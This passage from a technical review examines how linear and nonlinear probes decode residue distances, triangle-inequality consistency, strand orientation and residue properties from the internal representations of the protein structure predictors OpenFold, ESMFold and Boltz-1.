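The target distances can come from the network's own predicted structure or from an experimental one. Khire and colleagues use the distances in OpenFold's final structure. If OpenFold wrongly folded the hairpin fragment into a helix, the target distance between W2 and W11 would be 13.5 Å, and a good probe would predict that value. The score therefore measures how early a probe can decode the network's final distances, whether or not they are correct. If the targets were experimental distances, the score would also depend on the network's accuracy.

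Labels can also be incomplete. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, trained probes to detect helices from Boltz-1's single representation. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of predictions that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect probe. F1 was 0.85 against labels that the program DSSP computes for every residue from a 3D structure, but only 0.41 against SwissProt, a curated database that annotates only experimentally characterised regions. DSSP classified 90% of the apparent false positives against SwissProt as helices. Computing the DSSP labels from Boltz-1's own structures instead of AlphaFold's changed the helix score by only about 0.06 to 0.08.

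Researchers also have to decide whether to hold out whole proteins or individual pairs. Neighbouring pairs such as $z_{2,11}$ and $z_{2,10}$ have similar distances and probably similar vectors, so a probe trained on one can predict the distance for the other. Holding out pairs therefore shows only that the formula extends to new pairs in the training proteins, and researchers have to hold out whole proteins to test whether one formula works for new proteins.

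Long proteins can dominate a probe, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A protein of 400 residues has 79,800 pairs, about sixteen times as many as one of 100 residues. Khire and colleagues prevent this by averaging the squared error within each protein before averaging across the $P$ proteins:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_P}{P}$$

where $E_p$ is the mean squared error over the training pairs of protein $p$. Their main score is also an average over proteins, with R² computed separately for each one. Pooling all pairs before computing R² asks a different question. A probe that knew only how large each protein was could get a positive pooled R², because distances are longer in larger proteins, but it could not get a positive R² within any single protein.

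A probe can have some success using only separation along the chain. Liu and colleagues measured this baseline by predicting distance from $|i-j|$ alone and got an R² of 0.03. That probably understates how well separation predicts distance, since their regression fits a straight line, while the average distance in a compact protein rises steeply at first and then levels off. A linear probe on ESMFold's starting vectors can fit this curve better. The vectors have 128 entries each and take fewer than 70 distinct values, one for each offset up to the cutoff. If those vectors are linearly independent, the probe can assign every offset its own average distance. A fair baseline for early blocks would be the average distance at each offset, measured on the same proteins.

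A probe with more capacity can find information in less accessible forms, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. Control tasks, which Liu and colleagues describe as tasks that a probe can solve only by exploiting a confound, help to distinguish these two effects. For distance, a control could assign a random number to each chain separation and train the probe to predict it. If the probe succeeded, that would show that the vectors identify the separation, and that part of the probe's score on real distances might come from this information. In their tests on contacts, Liu and colleagues shuffled the trunk's features across examples, which preserves each feature's distribution but breaks its link to the residues. Adding the shuffled features to a probe changed its AUROC by no more than 0.010.

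### Distances through OpenFold's 48 blocks

Khire and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how a folding trunk represents distance from block to block. They selected 154 proteins from CAMEO, a continuous benchmark based on newly released structures, and 400 from ECOD, a classification of protein domains by ancestry, all with OpenFold predictions that had a TM-score above 0.7 against experiment. They removed two proteins with mismatched residue counts, leaving 552. They then ran OpenFold once on each protein, without recycling, and stored the pair vectors after every block.

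They trained four kinds of probe at each block:

- The shared linear probe uses one set of weights for all proteins.
- The separation-gated probe is a set of six shared linear probes, for residues 1, 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–49 and at least 50 positions apart. W2 and W11, nine positions apart, fall in the third group.
- The per-protein linear probe has separate weights for each protein.
- XGBoost, a nonlinear method, adds up the outputs of 700 small decision trees.

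For the shared probes and XGBoost, Khire and colleagues split the proteins into five groups with similar length distributions, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the test group so that each protein was tested once. The per-protein probe instead splits the pairs within a single protein. The hairpin fragment alone has too few pairs to fit this probe, with 66 pairs for 257 parameters, but a protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs.

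The R² of the shared linear probe rose in two stages:

| Block | 0 | 18 | 33 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

In a protein whose distances have a standard deviation of 8 Å, these values would correspond to typical errors of about 5.7, 3.3, 3.2 and 2.1 Å. The distance between W2 and W11 differs by 8 Å between a hairpin and a helix, so by block 18 a typical error would seldom be large enough to confuse the two. The per-protein probe and XGBoost showed a similar pattern, with transitions at about the same blocks. The two stages therefore appear even when each protein has its own formula or the probe is nonlinear.

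The middle of the trunk is less uneventful than the table suggests. Between blocks 25 and 30, the mean R² fell slightly for every kind of probe. Khire and colleagues also computed the mean absolute error separately for pairs at different true distances, which shows where the losses were:

| True distance | Blocks 1–20 | Blocks 20–30 | Blocks 30–47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Å | falls | rises for three of four probes | falls |
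| 5–10 Å | falls | rises for all four | falls |
| 10–40 Å | falls | roughly flat | falls |
| 40 Å or more | falls | rises slightly for three of four | falls |

W2 and W11 are 5.5 Å apart, within the range where every probe became less accurate and where most contacts occur. This loss of accuracy hardly affects R² because close pairs are a small minority in most proteins and contribute little to the total squared error.

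XGBoost also did worse at 5–10 Å, so the information had not simply changed from a linear form into one that decision trees could recover. It may have moved into the vectors of other pairs, or later blocks may have had to restore it. Khire and colleagues suggest that the middle blocks add evolutionary information or refine the residue vectors in ways that don't directly help a distance probe. The probes can't test that explanation because they use only the vectors of the pair whose distance they predict.

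### Rebuilding structures from decoded distances

An average error says little about whether the decoded distances describe a recognisable protein. Khire and colleagues therefore turned each table of predicted distances into a structure by classical multidimensional scaling, which works as follows:

1. Set any negative predictions to zero and square all the distances.
2. Subtract the average of each row and each column from the squared distances, add back the overall average, and multiply by −½. This gives a Gram matrix $B$ whose origin is the centre of the protein instead of a chosen residue.
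3. Find the eigenvectors of $B$ and keep the three with the largest positive eigenvalues.
4. Multiply each of these eigenvectors by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the x, y and z coordinates of the residues.

In matrix form:

$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,J D^{(2)} J, \qquad X = Q_3 \Lambda_3^{1/2}$$

$D^{(2)}$ is the table of squared distances, and $J$ carries out the subtraction of averages. $Q_3$ and $\Lambda_3$ hold the three eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

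Suppose a probe gives contradictory distances of 3 Å between residues 1 and 2, 4 Å between 2 and 3, and 8 Å between 1 and 3, which violate the triangle inequality by 1 Å. The eigenvalues of $B$ are 32.1, 0 and −2.5. Discarding the negative one puts the three residues on a line, with distances of about 3.6, 4.4 and 8.0 Å, so the method removes the violation by stretching the two short sides.

Because inconsistent distances can still yield a good structure, Khire and colleagues report two checks. One is the share of the positive eigenvalues' total that the top three account for, which is 1 for distances that fit exactly in three dimensions. The other, called stress, compares the decoded distances with those in the rebuilt structure:

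$$\mathrm{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij}^{\mathrm{MDS}}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat d_{ij}^{\,2}}}$$

In the small example, the changes of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 Å give a stress of about 0.08.

The mean TM-score against OpenFold's own final structure was above 0.4 in the earliest blocks for all four kinds of probe. It passed 0.5, the usual threshold for sharing an overall fold, by block 9 and 0.7 by block 18, then levelled off and rose again late in the trunk. A linear probe can therefore recover the rough fold of these proteins after about a fifth of the blocks. Distances can't distinguish a structure from its mirror image, so the group scored both versions and kept the higher score, which means the result doesn't show when the network determines handedness.

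The rebuilt structures may be more accurate than the individual distances used to build them. The method has many more distances than it needs to determine the shape, so partly independent errors tend to cancel. Even with a TM-score above 0.5 at block 9, many individual distances could have substantial errors, including the ones that determine which residues touch.

### The same kind of probe in three networks

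Lu and colleagues first probed ESMFold and later OpenFold and Boltz-1. They trained their linear probes on 400 proteins, half purely helical and half containing beta hairpins, and tested them on 200 others with the same mix. In all three networks, R² was low at block 0 and climbed to a plateau near 0.9, even though ESMFold takes its evolutionary information from a language model and the other two take it from an alignment.

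The test set was less independent of the training set for helices than for hairpins. Lu and colleagues allowed no hairpin protein to share more than 25% of its sequence with a helical protein or another selected hairpin protein. For helical proteins, they describe removing only duplicate sequences, so relatives of a training protein could appear in the test set. However, a probe with 129 parameters has little capacity to memorise training proteins.

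Their low values at block 0 contrast with the 0.50 that Khire and colleagues found there. Several differences could contribute:

- "Block 0" may refer to different points. Khire and colleagues stored vectors after each block, so their block 0 includes one full round of updates. Lu and colleagues attribute ESMFold's score at block 0 to the positional vectors with which the pair representation starts.
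- The networks have different starting points. AlphaFold2's design includes a smaller stack of four blocks that process additional aligned sequences before the 48 main blocks. These four blocks already update the pair vectors, with triangle operations of their own, so OpenFold's block 0 is not the beginning of its work on the pairs. ESMFold has no such stack.
- The probes get different inputs: both directions of a pair for Khire and colleagues, and one direction for Lu and colleagues.
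- The proteins differ. Khire and colleagues used a broad selection that OpenFold predicts well, while Lu and colleagues chose proteins for two structural motifs.

The difference in starting points can explain a gap between OpenFold and ESMFold, but not one between two studies of OpenFold. The most likely cause of the latter seems to be the timing of the measurement, since even one block can add a lot of information from the alignment. Running both probes on the same stored vectors would show whether this is the cause, and would take little compute.

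### Pair vectors compared with residue vectors

Liu and colleagues tested whether distance can be decoded only from the pair representation or also from the vectors of single residues. They sampled 60,000 residue pairs from 500 proteins, split them by protein, and fitted ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights. Each probe on the residue vectors received $s_i$, $s_j$ and their entry-by-entry product $s_i \odot s_j$, so that it could compare the two residues.

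| Input to the probe | R² for distance |
|---|---|
| ESMFold pair vector, block 47 | 0.67 |
| ESMFold pair vector, block 24 | 0.62 |
| Sparse code of the pair vector, block 47 | 0.69 |
| Sparse code of the pair vector, block 24 | 0.64 |
| ESM-2 (3 billion parameters), final layer | −0.11 |
| ESM-2 (3 billion parameters), layer 24 | −0.20 |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters), layer 24 | 0.00 |
| Chain separation only | 0.03 |

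The sparse code comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the pair vectors. It scores slightly higher than the pair vectors, although it can't contain more information than they do. The code has 4,096 entries and is computed by a nonlinear encoder, so a linear probe trained on it can fit nonlinear functions of the pair vectors.

A negative R² means that the probe did worse on new proteins than a constant guess. The probe failed to generalise, but the information may still be present. The larger ESM-2 model has 2,560 numbers per residue and gives the probe 7,680 inputs, 60 times as many as a pair vector does. The product term also only compares matching entries of the two residue vectors, so it misses relationships between, say, entry 5 of one and entry 90 of the other. Liu and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies that decoded contacts from protein language models.

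ESMFold's design also supports this reading. Apart from chain offsets, the trunk's only information about a protein comes from ESM-2's residue vectors, so those vectors together must determine the distances it predicts. The result is better understood as showing how easily distances can be decoded. After the trunk has run, a simple formula can recover a distance from one pair's vector, whereas the formula that Liu and colleagues tried could not recover it from two residue vectors.

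The same contrast appeared for contacts. A logistic regression on ESM-2's final layer distinguished contacts from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.636. Adding the trunk's sparse code raised it to 0.954, a gain far outside the range of the shuffled control. This test covered 220 pairs per protein, again with separate proteins for training and testing.

The R² of 0.67 that Liu and colleagues found at ESMFold's last block is well below the plateau near 0.9 that Lu and colleagues report for the same network. Recycling doesn't seem to explain the difference. Lu and colleagues switched it off, while Liu and colleagues ran the trunk with its full number of recycles, which should make distances easier to decode if it has any effect. The choice of proteins and pairs is a more plausible cause. R² compares the errors with the spread of the distances, so a typical error of 4 Å gives 0.84 when the distances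 have a standard deviation of 10 Å but only 0.67 when it is 7 Å. Errors may also have been larger in Liu and colleagues' sample. In either case, the R² depends on the proteins tested as well as the network.

### Distances within and between chains

The probes described so far measure distances within single chains. Boltz-1 can also predict complexes of several molecules, where some vectors in the pair representation describe pairs of residues in the same chain and others describe pairs in different chains. A 2026 workshop study, *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?*, applied linear probes to each group separately.

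The vectors already contained most of the distance information within chains when they left the alignment module. Distances between chains became readable gradually across the Pairformer blocks in each recycle. One possible reason is that an alignment provides many examples of mutations that occur together within a chain, but finding such mutations across two chains requires matching sequences from the same organism, which is often difficult.

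The split helps identify where the triangle operations contribute. Boltz-1's Pairformer has no sequence-to-pair pathway, so any increase in decodable distance information there must come from other pairs, through the triangle operations, or from rearranging what the pair's vector already held. Distances between chains are therefore a promising place to look for triangle operations that combine geometric information. For a single chain, much of the distance map can already be decoded before the Pairformer, though the alignment module also has triangle operations.

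The result is also consistent with the low R² at block 0 in Lu and colleagues' Boltz-1 probes, if those probes use the same block numbering as their patching experiments. In the patching experiments, blocks 0 to 3 are the alignment module, so at block 0 most of the information from the alignment has not yet reached the pair representation.

### What a readable distance leaves open

The distogram loss almost guarantees that a distance probe will succeed at the last block. Liu and colleagues point out that pair vectors also outperform residue vectors at intermediate blocks, which aren't inputs to the distogram head. That makes the finding less trivial, but the loss can still influence those blocks, because anything a block adds to a pair vector stays there until a later block cancels it. For example, if block 18 adds a distance in the form the distogram head uses, that distance is still present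 at block 47, the last block, and lowers the loss.

Applying the probe fitted at block 47 to block 18, without refitting it, would test this. A high score would suggest that the network builds up the head's format from early on, and a low score would suggest that it first stores distances in some other form. Khire and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both fitted a new probe at every block, so their curves can't distinguish these cases.

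Errors at long distances provide some evidence that the distogram loss isn't the whole explanation. AlphaFold2's distogram head doesn't distinguish between distances beyond 22 Å, yet Khire and colleagues found that errors for pairs at least 40 Å apart also fell over the last third of the trunk. The loss on atom positions is a likely source of this improvement, since the structure module takes the pair vectors as input and has to place distant parts of the protein correctly. But the probe doesn't show that the structure module uses the direction $w$ that the regression found.

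Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction in Boltz-1's single representation that identified beta-strand residues in unseen proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it to the residue vectors at the end of the trunk didn't increase the share of strand in the predicted structures. They also tried adding it at twelve earlier blocks, and none gave a measurable increase. Directions for helix and coil, found in the same way, did change the structures. They suggest that Boltz-1 stores the pairing of strands in the pair vectors, which edits to its single representation can't change. Distance probes on the pair vectors avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues were able to bring strands together by pushing pair vectors along the probe's direction, but they could not have predicted this from the probe's R² alone.

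## Counting triangle-inequality violations block by block

If the triangle operations make the network's distances consistent, distances decoded from later blocks should violate the triangle inequality less than those from earlier ones. Khire and colleagues checked this in OpenFold with the four kinds of probe they had trained to predict distances. Violations rose over the first blocks, fell, rose in the middle of the trunk and fell again towards the end.

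### Measuring a violation

For any three residues, let $\hat a \le \hat b \le \hat c$ be the three decoded distances in order of length. The excess is the amount by which the longest exceeds the other two combined:

$$\delta = \max(\hat c - \hat a - \hat b,\; 0)$$

Khire and colleagues compute $\delta$ for every set of three residues in a protein, after setting negative decoded distances to zero. The hairpin fragment has 220 such triples and a protein of 100 residues has 161,700. Two scores summarise the $T$ triples of a protein:

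$$\text{violation fraction} = \frac{\text{number of triples with } \delta > 0}{T}, \qquad \text{normalized mean violation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\delta_t}{r_t}$$

$$r_t = \sqrt{\frac{a_t^2 + b_t^2 + c_t^2}{3}}$$

The sides $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from OpenFold's final structure, so the divisor $r_t$ is the same at every block and for every probe. The violation fraction counts an excess of 0.01 Å the same as one of 10 Å. The group's main score is the normalized mean violation, which takes size into account.

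Suppose three residues are 10, 10 and 19.9 Å apart. If a probe decodes these distances as 10, 10 and 20.2 Å, then $\delta$ is 0.2 Å, $r$ is 14.1 Å, and the triple contributes about 0.014 to the sum. An error of only 0.3 Å in one distance causes this violation because the middle residue lies just 1.0 Å off the line between the other two, so the two shorter true distances add up to only 0.1 Å more than the longest.

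*The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (2021) shows that when a triangle has two equal sides, one coordinate becomes imaginary if the third side is more than twice as long as either equal side. In the decoded triple, the squared distance of the middle residue from the line through the other two would be −2.0 Å². The triangle inequality and the Gram matrix condition are therefore the same test for three points and differ only for larger sets.

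Other shapes tolerate much larger errors. The table gives the chance of a violation if each decoded side has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 Å:

| True sides (Å) | Largest angle | Slack (Å) | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 19.9 | 168° | 0.1 | 48% |
| 10, 10, 17.3 | 120° | 2.7 | 6% |
| 10, 10, 14.1 | 90° | 5.9 | 0.04% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 60° | 10 | less than 1 in 10 million |

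Nearly straight triples occur in every beta strand. S1, T3 and E5 in the hairpin lie almost on a line, so a small error in any of their three distances can produce a violation. A high violation fraction may mean only that a protein has many such triples.

Khire and colleagues therefore also sort triples by their shape in the final structure. They divide them into thirds by size, area and relative slack, $(a+b-c)/c$, and into three classes by largest angle (below 88°, 88–92° and above 92°). They plot both scores for every class, but none of their conclusions depends on a difference between classes. Relative slack is the most useful of these divisions, because the class above 92° combines triples at 93°, which seldom fail, with triples at 168°, which fail about half the time. Small errors could explain a rise confined to the third with the least slack. A violation in the third with the most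 slack requires large errors and would be better evidence that the decoded distances contradict one another.

### Two rises and two falls

All four probes gave the same sequence of changes in the normalized mean violation. The right-hand column gives the shared linear probe's R² for comparison:

| Blocks | Violations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6–10 | rise to a first peak | rises |
| 6–10 to 20–22 | fall to a trough | rises until about block 18 |
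| 20–22 to 30–34 | rise to a second peak | nearly flat, with a slight fall from 25 to 30 |
| 30–34 to 47 | fall | rises |

Triangle-inequality violations increase both over the first several blocks, as the decoded distances become more accurate, and between blocks 25 and 30, as the distances become less accurate.

Jumper and colleagues wrote that a structural hypothesis arises early in AlphaFold2's trunk and "is continuously refined". The violation curve doesn't fit steady refinement, at least for distances that these probes can decode. Lu and colleagues describe a single late stage in which spatial information accumulates, while Khire and colleagues argue from their results that geometric refinement happens in at least two episodes.

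To check that the turning points were not noise, Khire and colleagues first identified candidate peaks and troughs. A peak had to be higher than each of the five blocks before it and the five after it, and straight lines fitted to each side had to slope up before the peak and down after it. Troughs had to meet the reverse conditions. Only blocks 5 to 42 have enough neighbours for this test.

They then compared each protein's value at the candidate block with its average over the five preceding blocks and with its average over the five following blocks. Both differences had to be significant in a t-test across the 552 proteins. They ran this test for four probes, thirteen groups of triples, 38 blocks and both directions, which made 3,952 tests per score. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings to 5%.

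All 14 candidate turning points in the normalized mean violation over all triples passed the test. Twelve are the two peaks and the trough for each of the four probes. The other two, at blocks 36 and 40, appeared only with the shared linear probe and are presumably a further trough and peak, so the number of separate declines depends on the probe. For the violation fraction, 10 of 13 candidates passed. With 552 proteins, the test can detect very small bumps, so passing it shows that the turning points recur across proteins, but not that they are large.

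The pattern was much weaker with XGBoost, the nonlinear probe, especially between blocks 20 and 30, where its violations rose only modestly. All the shared probes take the same pair vectors as input, so a difference between them can't come from the network. Part of the linear probes' second rise may come from information moving into a form that a linear formula decodes less consistently. XGBoost may also smooth its predictions and so hide some contradictions. Either way, the violation count depends on both the pair vectors and the probe.

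Even an ideal probe could produce violations, because each prediction uses only the vectors of its own pair, and different pairs may contain different evidence about the same three residues. If the vector for W2 and W11 already reflects their contact but the vector for W2 and K12 does not, the best estimates from the two vectors can contradict each other.

The result is also limited because Khire and colleagues kept only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, and predictions can develop differently for harder proteins. When Jumper and colleagues followed AlphaFold2's predictions through the trunk, both domains of the bacterial protein LmrP had the correct structure early. The structure of Orf8, a coronavirus protein, changed several times and needed nearly the full depth. An average over well-predicted proteins could miss the behaviour of a protein like Orf8.

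The runs also did not use recycling. A second pass would start from the distances in a finished structure, so violations might start low and never form the first peak. No one appears to have measured the curve with recycling, or in ESMFold or Boltz-1.

### Why a poor probe can look consistent

A probe that predicts 20 Å for every pair has learned nothing about the protein, yet it never violates the triangle inequality, because it makes every triangle equilateral. Weak probes behave partly like this. A least-squares probe that can't determine a distance stays close to the average distance $\bar d$, and its average prediction for a pair at true distance $d$ is roughly

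$$R^2 d + (1 - R^2)\,\bar d$$

Take a protein with an average distance of 20 Å and a standard deviation of 8 Å. At an R² of 0.5, a true distance of 10 Å decodes as 15 Å on average, while 19.9 Å stays almost unchanged. The nearly straight triple from above then has about 10 Å of slack instead of 0.1 Å. As R² rises, this artificial slack disappears, but so does the random scatter that causes violations. If the scatter is normal and independent for each side, the two effects combine as follows for this triple:

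| R² | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slack (Å) | 20 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Scatter of each side (Å) | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean excess $\delta$ (Å) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.41 |

The mean excess rises and then falls, although only the accuracy of the probe's distance predictions changes. This example is too simple to reproduce OpenFold's curve. In the example, the excess peaks at an R² of about 0.88, which the shared linear probe reaches only after block 33, long after the first peak in the measured violations. But the example shows that violations can rise as a probe improves, without the network's distances becoming less consistent.

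Probe error more directly explains the second rise, which occurs between blocks 20 and 34. Over most of those blocks, every probe's errors grew on pairs 5–10 Å apart.

### Shuffling the errors

To separate the size of the errors from their arrangement, Khire and colleagues built two null models, artificial sets of distances with similar errors in random places. For each protein, probe and block, they compute the error of every decoded distance and sort the pairs into ten bins by true distance, with boundaries at 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30, 40 and 55 Å. They then make new errors in two ways:

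- In the Gaussian null, they replace each error with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of the errors in that bin.
- In the permuted null, they shuffle the actual errors among the pairs in the bin.

They add the new errors to the true distances, count violations as before, and average over three random draws.

The decoded distances had far fewer violations than either null at every block and for every probe. The errors therefore tend to preserve the triangle inequality. This could happen if a probe decoded a wrong but physically possible structure. Suppose it decoded the hairpin as if the second strand had slid 2 Å along the first. Most distances between the strands would be wrong, but they would all satisfy the triangle inequality because they would come from one possible structure. Shuffling the same errors would create violations.

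Khire and colleagues infer that the sizes of the errors alone do not explain the violations, and that decoded distances are a reasonable way to measure consistency in the pair representation. The first inference is sound, but a gap between decoded distances and nulls can arise without any coordination between the network's predictions. The probe that always predicts 20 Å would also have fewer violations than its own nulls. For that probe, pairs at 21 and 29 Å have errors of −1 and −9 Å. Both pairs lie in the bin from 20 to 30 Å, so the permuted null can swap their errors, which gives distances of 12 and 28 Å. A triple with sides of 12, 12 and 28 Å has an excess of 4 Å.

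Narrower bins leave less room for such swaps. For the shared linear probe, Khire and colleagues repeated the permuted null with 5 and 20 bins, and with the ten distance bins divided further by separation along the chain. The gap shrank as the bins became finer, as this explanation predicts, but it did not disappear.

The pull towards the average also becomes weak late in the trunk. At an R² of 0.93, it changes the error by only about 0.7 Å across a bin 10 Å wide, while a typical error in a protein with a standard deviation of 8 Å is about 2 Å. Most of the gap at the last block therefore probably comes from errors that really are coordinated across pairs. The triangle operations could cause this coordination, but a simpler possible cause is that pairs share information about a residue. The vectors $z_{2,10}$ and $z_{2,11}$ both draw on what the network has stored about W2, so an error in that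 information would affect both distances similarly.

The change with depth is harder to interpret than the gap. The nulls rise and fall over the blocks much as the decoded distances do, even though the nulls' errors are not coordinated across triangles. Most of the curve's shape could therefore come from changes in the size and bias of the probes' errors. Khire and colleagues acknowledge that it is "unclear if the trend reflects deliberate refinement of geometry", although their "match and correct" hypothesis treats the two declines as episodes of geometric refinement. They leave testing whether particular components cause the declines to future work.

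It would be more informative to plot the decoded violations as a share of the null violations at each block. If that share fell with depth, the errors would be getting better coordinated as well as smaller. If it stayed level, the falling violation count would provide little information beyond the falling error.

### Diagnostics that go beyond triangles

Khire and colleagues also plot the two checks on their rebuilt structures, the top three eigenvalues' share and the stress, for every block, but they base no conclusion on them. Three small examples from earlier show which kinds of inconsistency each score detects:

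| Decoded distances | Largest $\delta$ | Top-three share | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, 3, 4 and 8 Å apart | 1 Å | 1 | 0.08 |
| Three points 2 Å apart and a fourth 1 Å from each | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Five points, all the same distance apart | 0 | 0.75 | roughly 0.2 to 0.3 |

The top-three share detects the five points, which need a fourth dimension. It gives the other two sets a perfect score because it leaves out negative eigenvalues, which make those sets impossible. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) note in *Euclidean Distance Matrices* that for points in three dimensions, the table of squared distances has a rank of at most 5, however many points there are. But for large sets, tables that meet only this condition still have about a third more free numbers than the points have coordinates.

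Stress detects the inconsistency in all three examples but can overstate it. Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021), in *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, explain that the classical method finds the closest match to the Gram matrix, which is generally not the closest match to the distances. In the second example, the method leaves the three outer points 2 Å apart and moves the fourth to 1.15 Å from each. Pulling the outer points in to 1.93 Å apart would lower the stress from 0.069 to 0.060. The reported stress is therefore an upper limit on the lowest stress that any three-dimensional structure could achieve.

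Sonthalia and colleagues also show that part of the method's error in squared distances depends on the square of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so many small negative eigenvalues can add up to a large error. Centring the points sets one eigenvalue to zero, and a protein of 100 residues has up to 96 others to discard. A good rebuilt fold therefore doesn't rule out a large total mismatch.

Comparing stress with the probe's error would measure coordination without distance bins. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 distances, but 294 numbers determine its shape. If the errors were small, independent and equally large, the best-fitting structure could reproduce only about 6% of the total squared error, leaving the other 94% as mismatch. If the errors came from a wrong but possible structure, there would be no mismatch. Dokmanić and colleagues note that the same redundancy makes it possible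 to remove noise from distance data, including the uncertain distances between hydrogen atoms in proteins obtained by nuclear magnetic resonance.

### Locating the cause within a block

Khire and colleagues stored the pair vectors only at the end of each block, so a fall in violations from one block to the next could come from the triangle operations, the pair transition or new information from the alignment. They also didn't measure violations before the first triangle operation.

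Researchers could isolate the effect of the triangle operations better by storing the vectors immediately before and after them in a single block. They could then fit the same kind of probe at both points and compare each violation count with its own nulls. If violations fell by more than expected from the change in probe error across the triangle operations, but not across the pair transition in the same block, the triangle operations would have a measurable effect on consistency. Repeating the comparison on a network trained without triangle attention, such as Pairmixer, would show whether the multiplicative updates are enough to produce this effect.

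Khire and colleagues bypassed the triangle operations in a separate experiment, but they scored it by the accuracy of the final structure. They did not count violations in the altered runs, so the experiment can't show whether the decoded distances became less consistent without the operations.

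## Decoding secondary structure, orientation and residue properties

A structure predictor has to infer more about a protein than the distances between its residues. Some properties belong to one residue, such as whether W2 lies in a strand, how deeply it is buried in the protein, or whether it takes part in catalysis. Others are relations between two residues, such as whether W2 touches W11, whether their strands run parallel or antiparallel, and how one residue's backbone is turned relative to the other's. Liu and colleagues found that relations are much easier to decode from ESMFold's trunk than from ESM-2's residue vectors, while properties of one residue are barely easier. This contrast is probably real, although their baseline exaggerates it.

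### What the trunk adds to ESM-2

Liu and colleagues also applied their contact test to seven other properties. For each, they compared a probe on ESM-2's final layer with one that also received the trunk's sparse code. This code apparently encoded the pair vectors for relations and the single representation for residue properties. For the residue properties, they sampled 70 residues per protein.

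The last column of the table is a further calculation from their scores. It shows the share of ranking errors that the trunk code removed, with 1 minus the AUROC as the error rate.

| Property | Residues involved | ESM-2 alone | With trunk code | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | two | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 | 87% |
| Ladder continuation | two | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 | 59% |
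| Strand orientation | two | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 | 68% |
| Metal binding | one | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 | 64% |
| Strand | one | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 | 21% |
| Active site | one | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 | 27% |
| Ligand binding | one | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 | 1% |
| Burial | one | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0% |

A ladder is a run of neighbouring pairs between two strands, such as W2 with W11, T3 with T10 and W4 with W9. The ladder probe presumably predicts whether such a run continues. All three relations gained far more than the shuffled control's limit of 0.010. Metal binding was the only residue property to exceed that limit, and it did so only barely.

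Scores for several residue properties had little room to improve. ESM-2 alone scored 0.978 on metal binding, so the 0.014 gain from adding the trunk code removed about as large a share of the errors as the code removed for strand orientation. Burial and ligand binding are better evidence that the trunk adds little, because their probes still made many errors and the code didn't reduce them. Liu and colleagues make this point about burial.

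Part of the gain on contacts may come from chain separation. Neighbouring alpha carbons are 3.8 Å apart, so residues two positions apart are at most 7.6 Å from each other and always count as contacts under an 8 Å cutoff. A protein of 100 residues has 197 pairs that are one or two positions apart. If the sample included such pairs, a probe on the trunk code could identify them as contacts without any information about the fold, because ESMFold's pair vectors start out encoding chain offset. The ESM-2 probe must recover it from two separate residue vectors. A baseline that adds chain separation to the ESM-2 vectors would remove this advantage.

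### Parallel or antiparallel

Strand orientation is a stricter test than contact because the distance between two residues doesn't determine it. In the hairpin, W2 faces W11 and the next residue, T3, faces T10. If the strands ran in the same direction, T3 would face K12 instead, but W2 and W11 could still be 5.5 Å apart.

A probe could still use distance if parallel pairs were, on average, closer together than antiparallel ones. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues used only residues paired across two strands and compared the two classes within the same range of distances. The two classes' average distances then differed by 0.05 Å, and distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.511, close to chance.

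For this test, Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.965 for the trunk's pair code and 0.862 for ESM-2 in the text, but 0.959 and 0.873 in the table. The 0.965 appears to be the score of the pair code alone, and the 0.959 the score of the pair code and ESM-2 together. Adding thousands of inputs can slightly lower a probe's score on new proteins. The two ESM-2 scores should be the same, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The gain over ESM-2 is 0.086 using the table and 0.103 using the text, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

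The result suggests that a pair vector encodes more than the distance between its two residues. For the probe to separate the two orientations, $z_{2,11}$ has to contain information about the surrounding pairs, such as whether T3 is near T10 or K12. That information could come from triangle operations or the sequence-to-pair pathway, and the probe can't distinguish between them.

Matching on distance does not control for chain separation. Two strands joined by a tight turn must be antiparallel, because the chain reverses direction. Neighbouring parallel strands need a longer connection that brings the chain back to the end where the first strand began. A pair nine positions apart, like W2 and W11, is therefore almost certain to be antiparallel, and the pair vector encodes that offset from the start. Also matching the classes on separation would show how much of the 0.965 depends on it.

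### Contacts in ESM-2's attention maps

ESM-2 has learned more about contacts than its contact score of 0.636 suggests. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked ESM-2's attention heads by how well each one's weights identified contacts in ten labelled proteins, then averaged the maps of the best heads. His score for long-range contacts (between residues at least 24 positions apart) was the fraction of the $L/2$ highest-ranked pairs that were real contacts, where $L$ is the number of residues in the protein.

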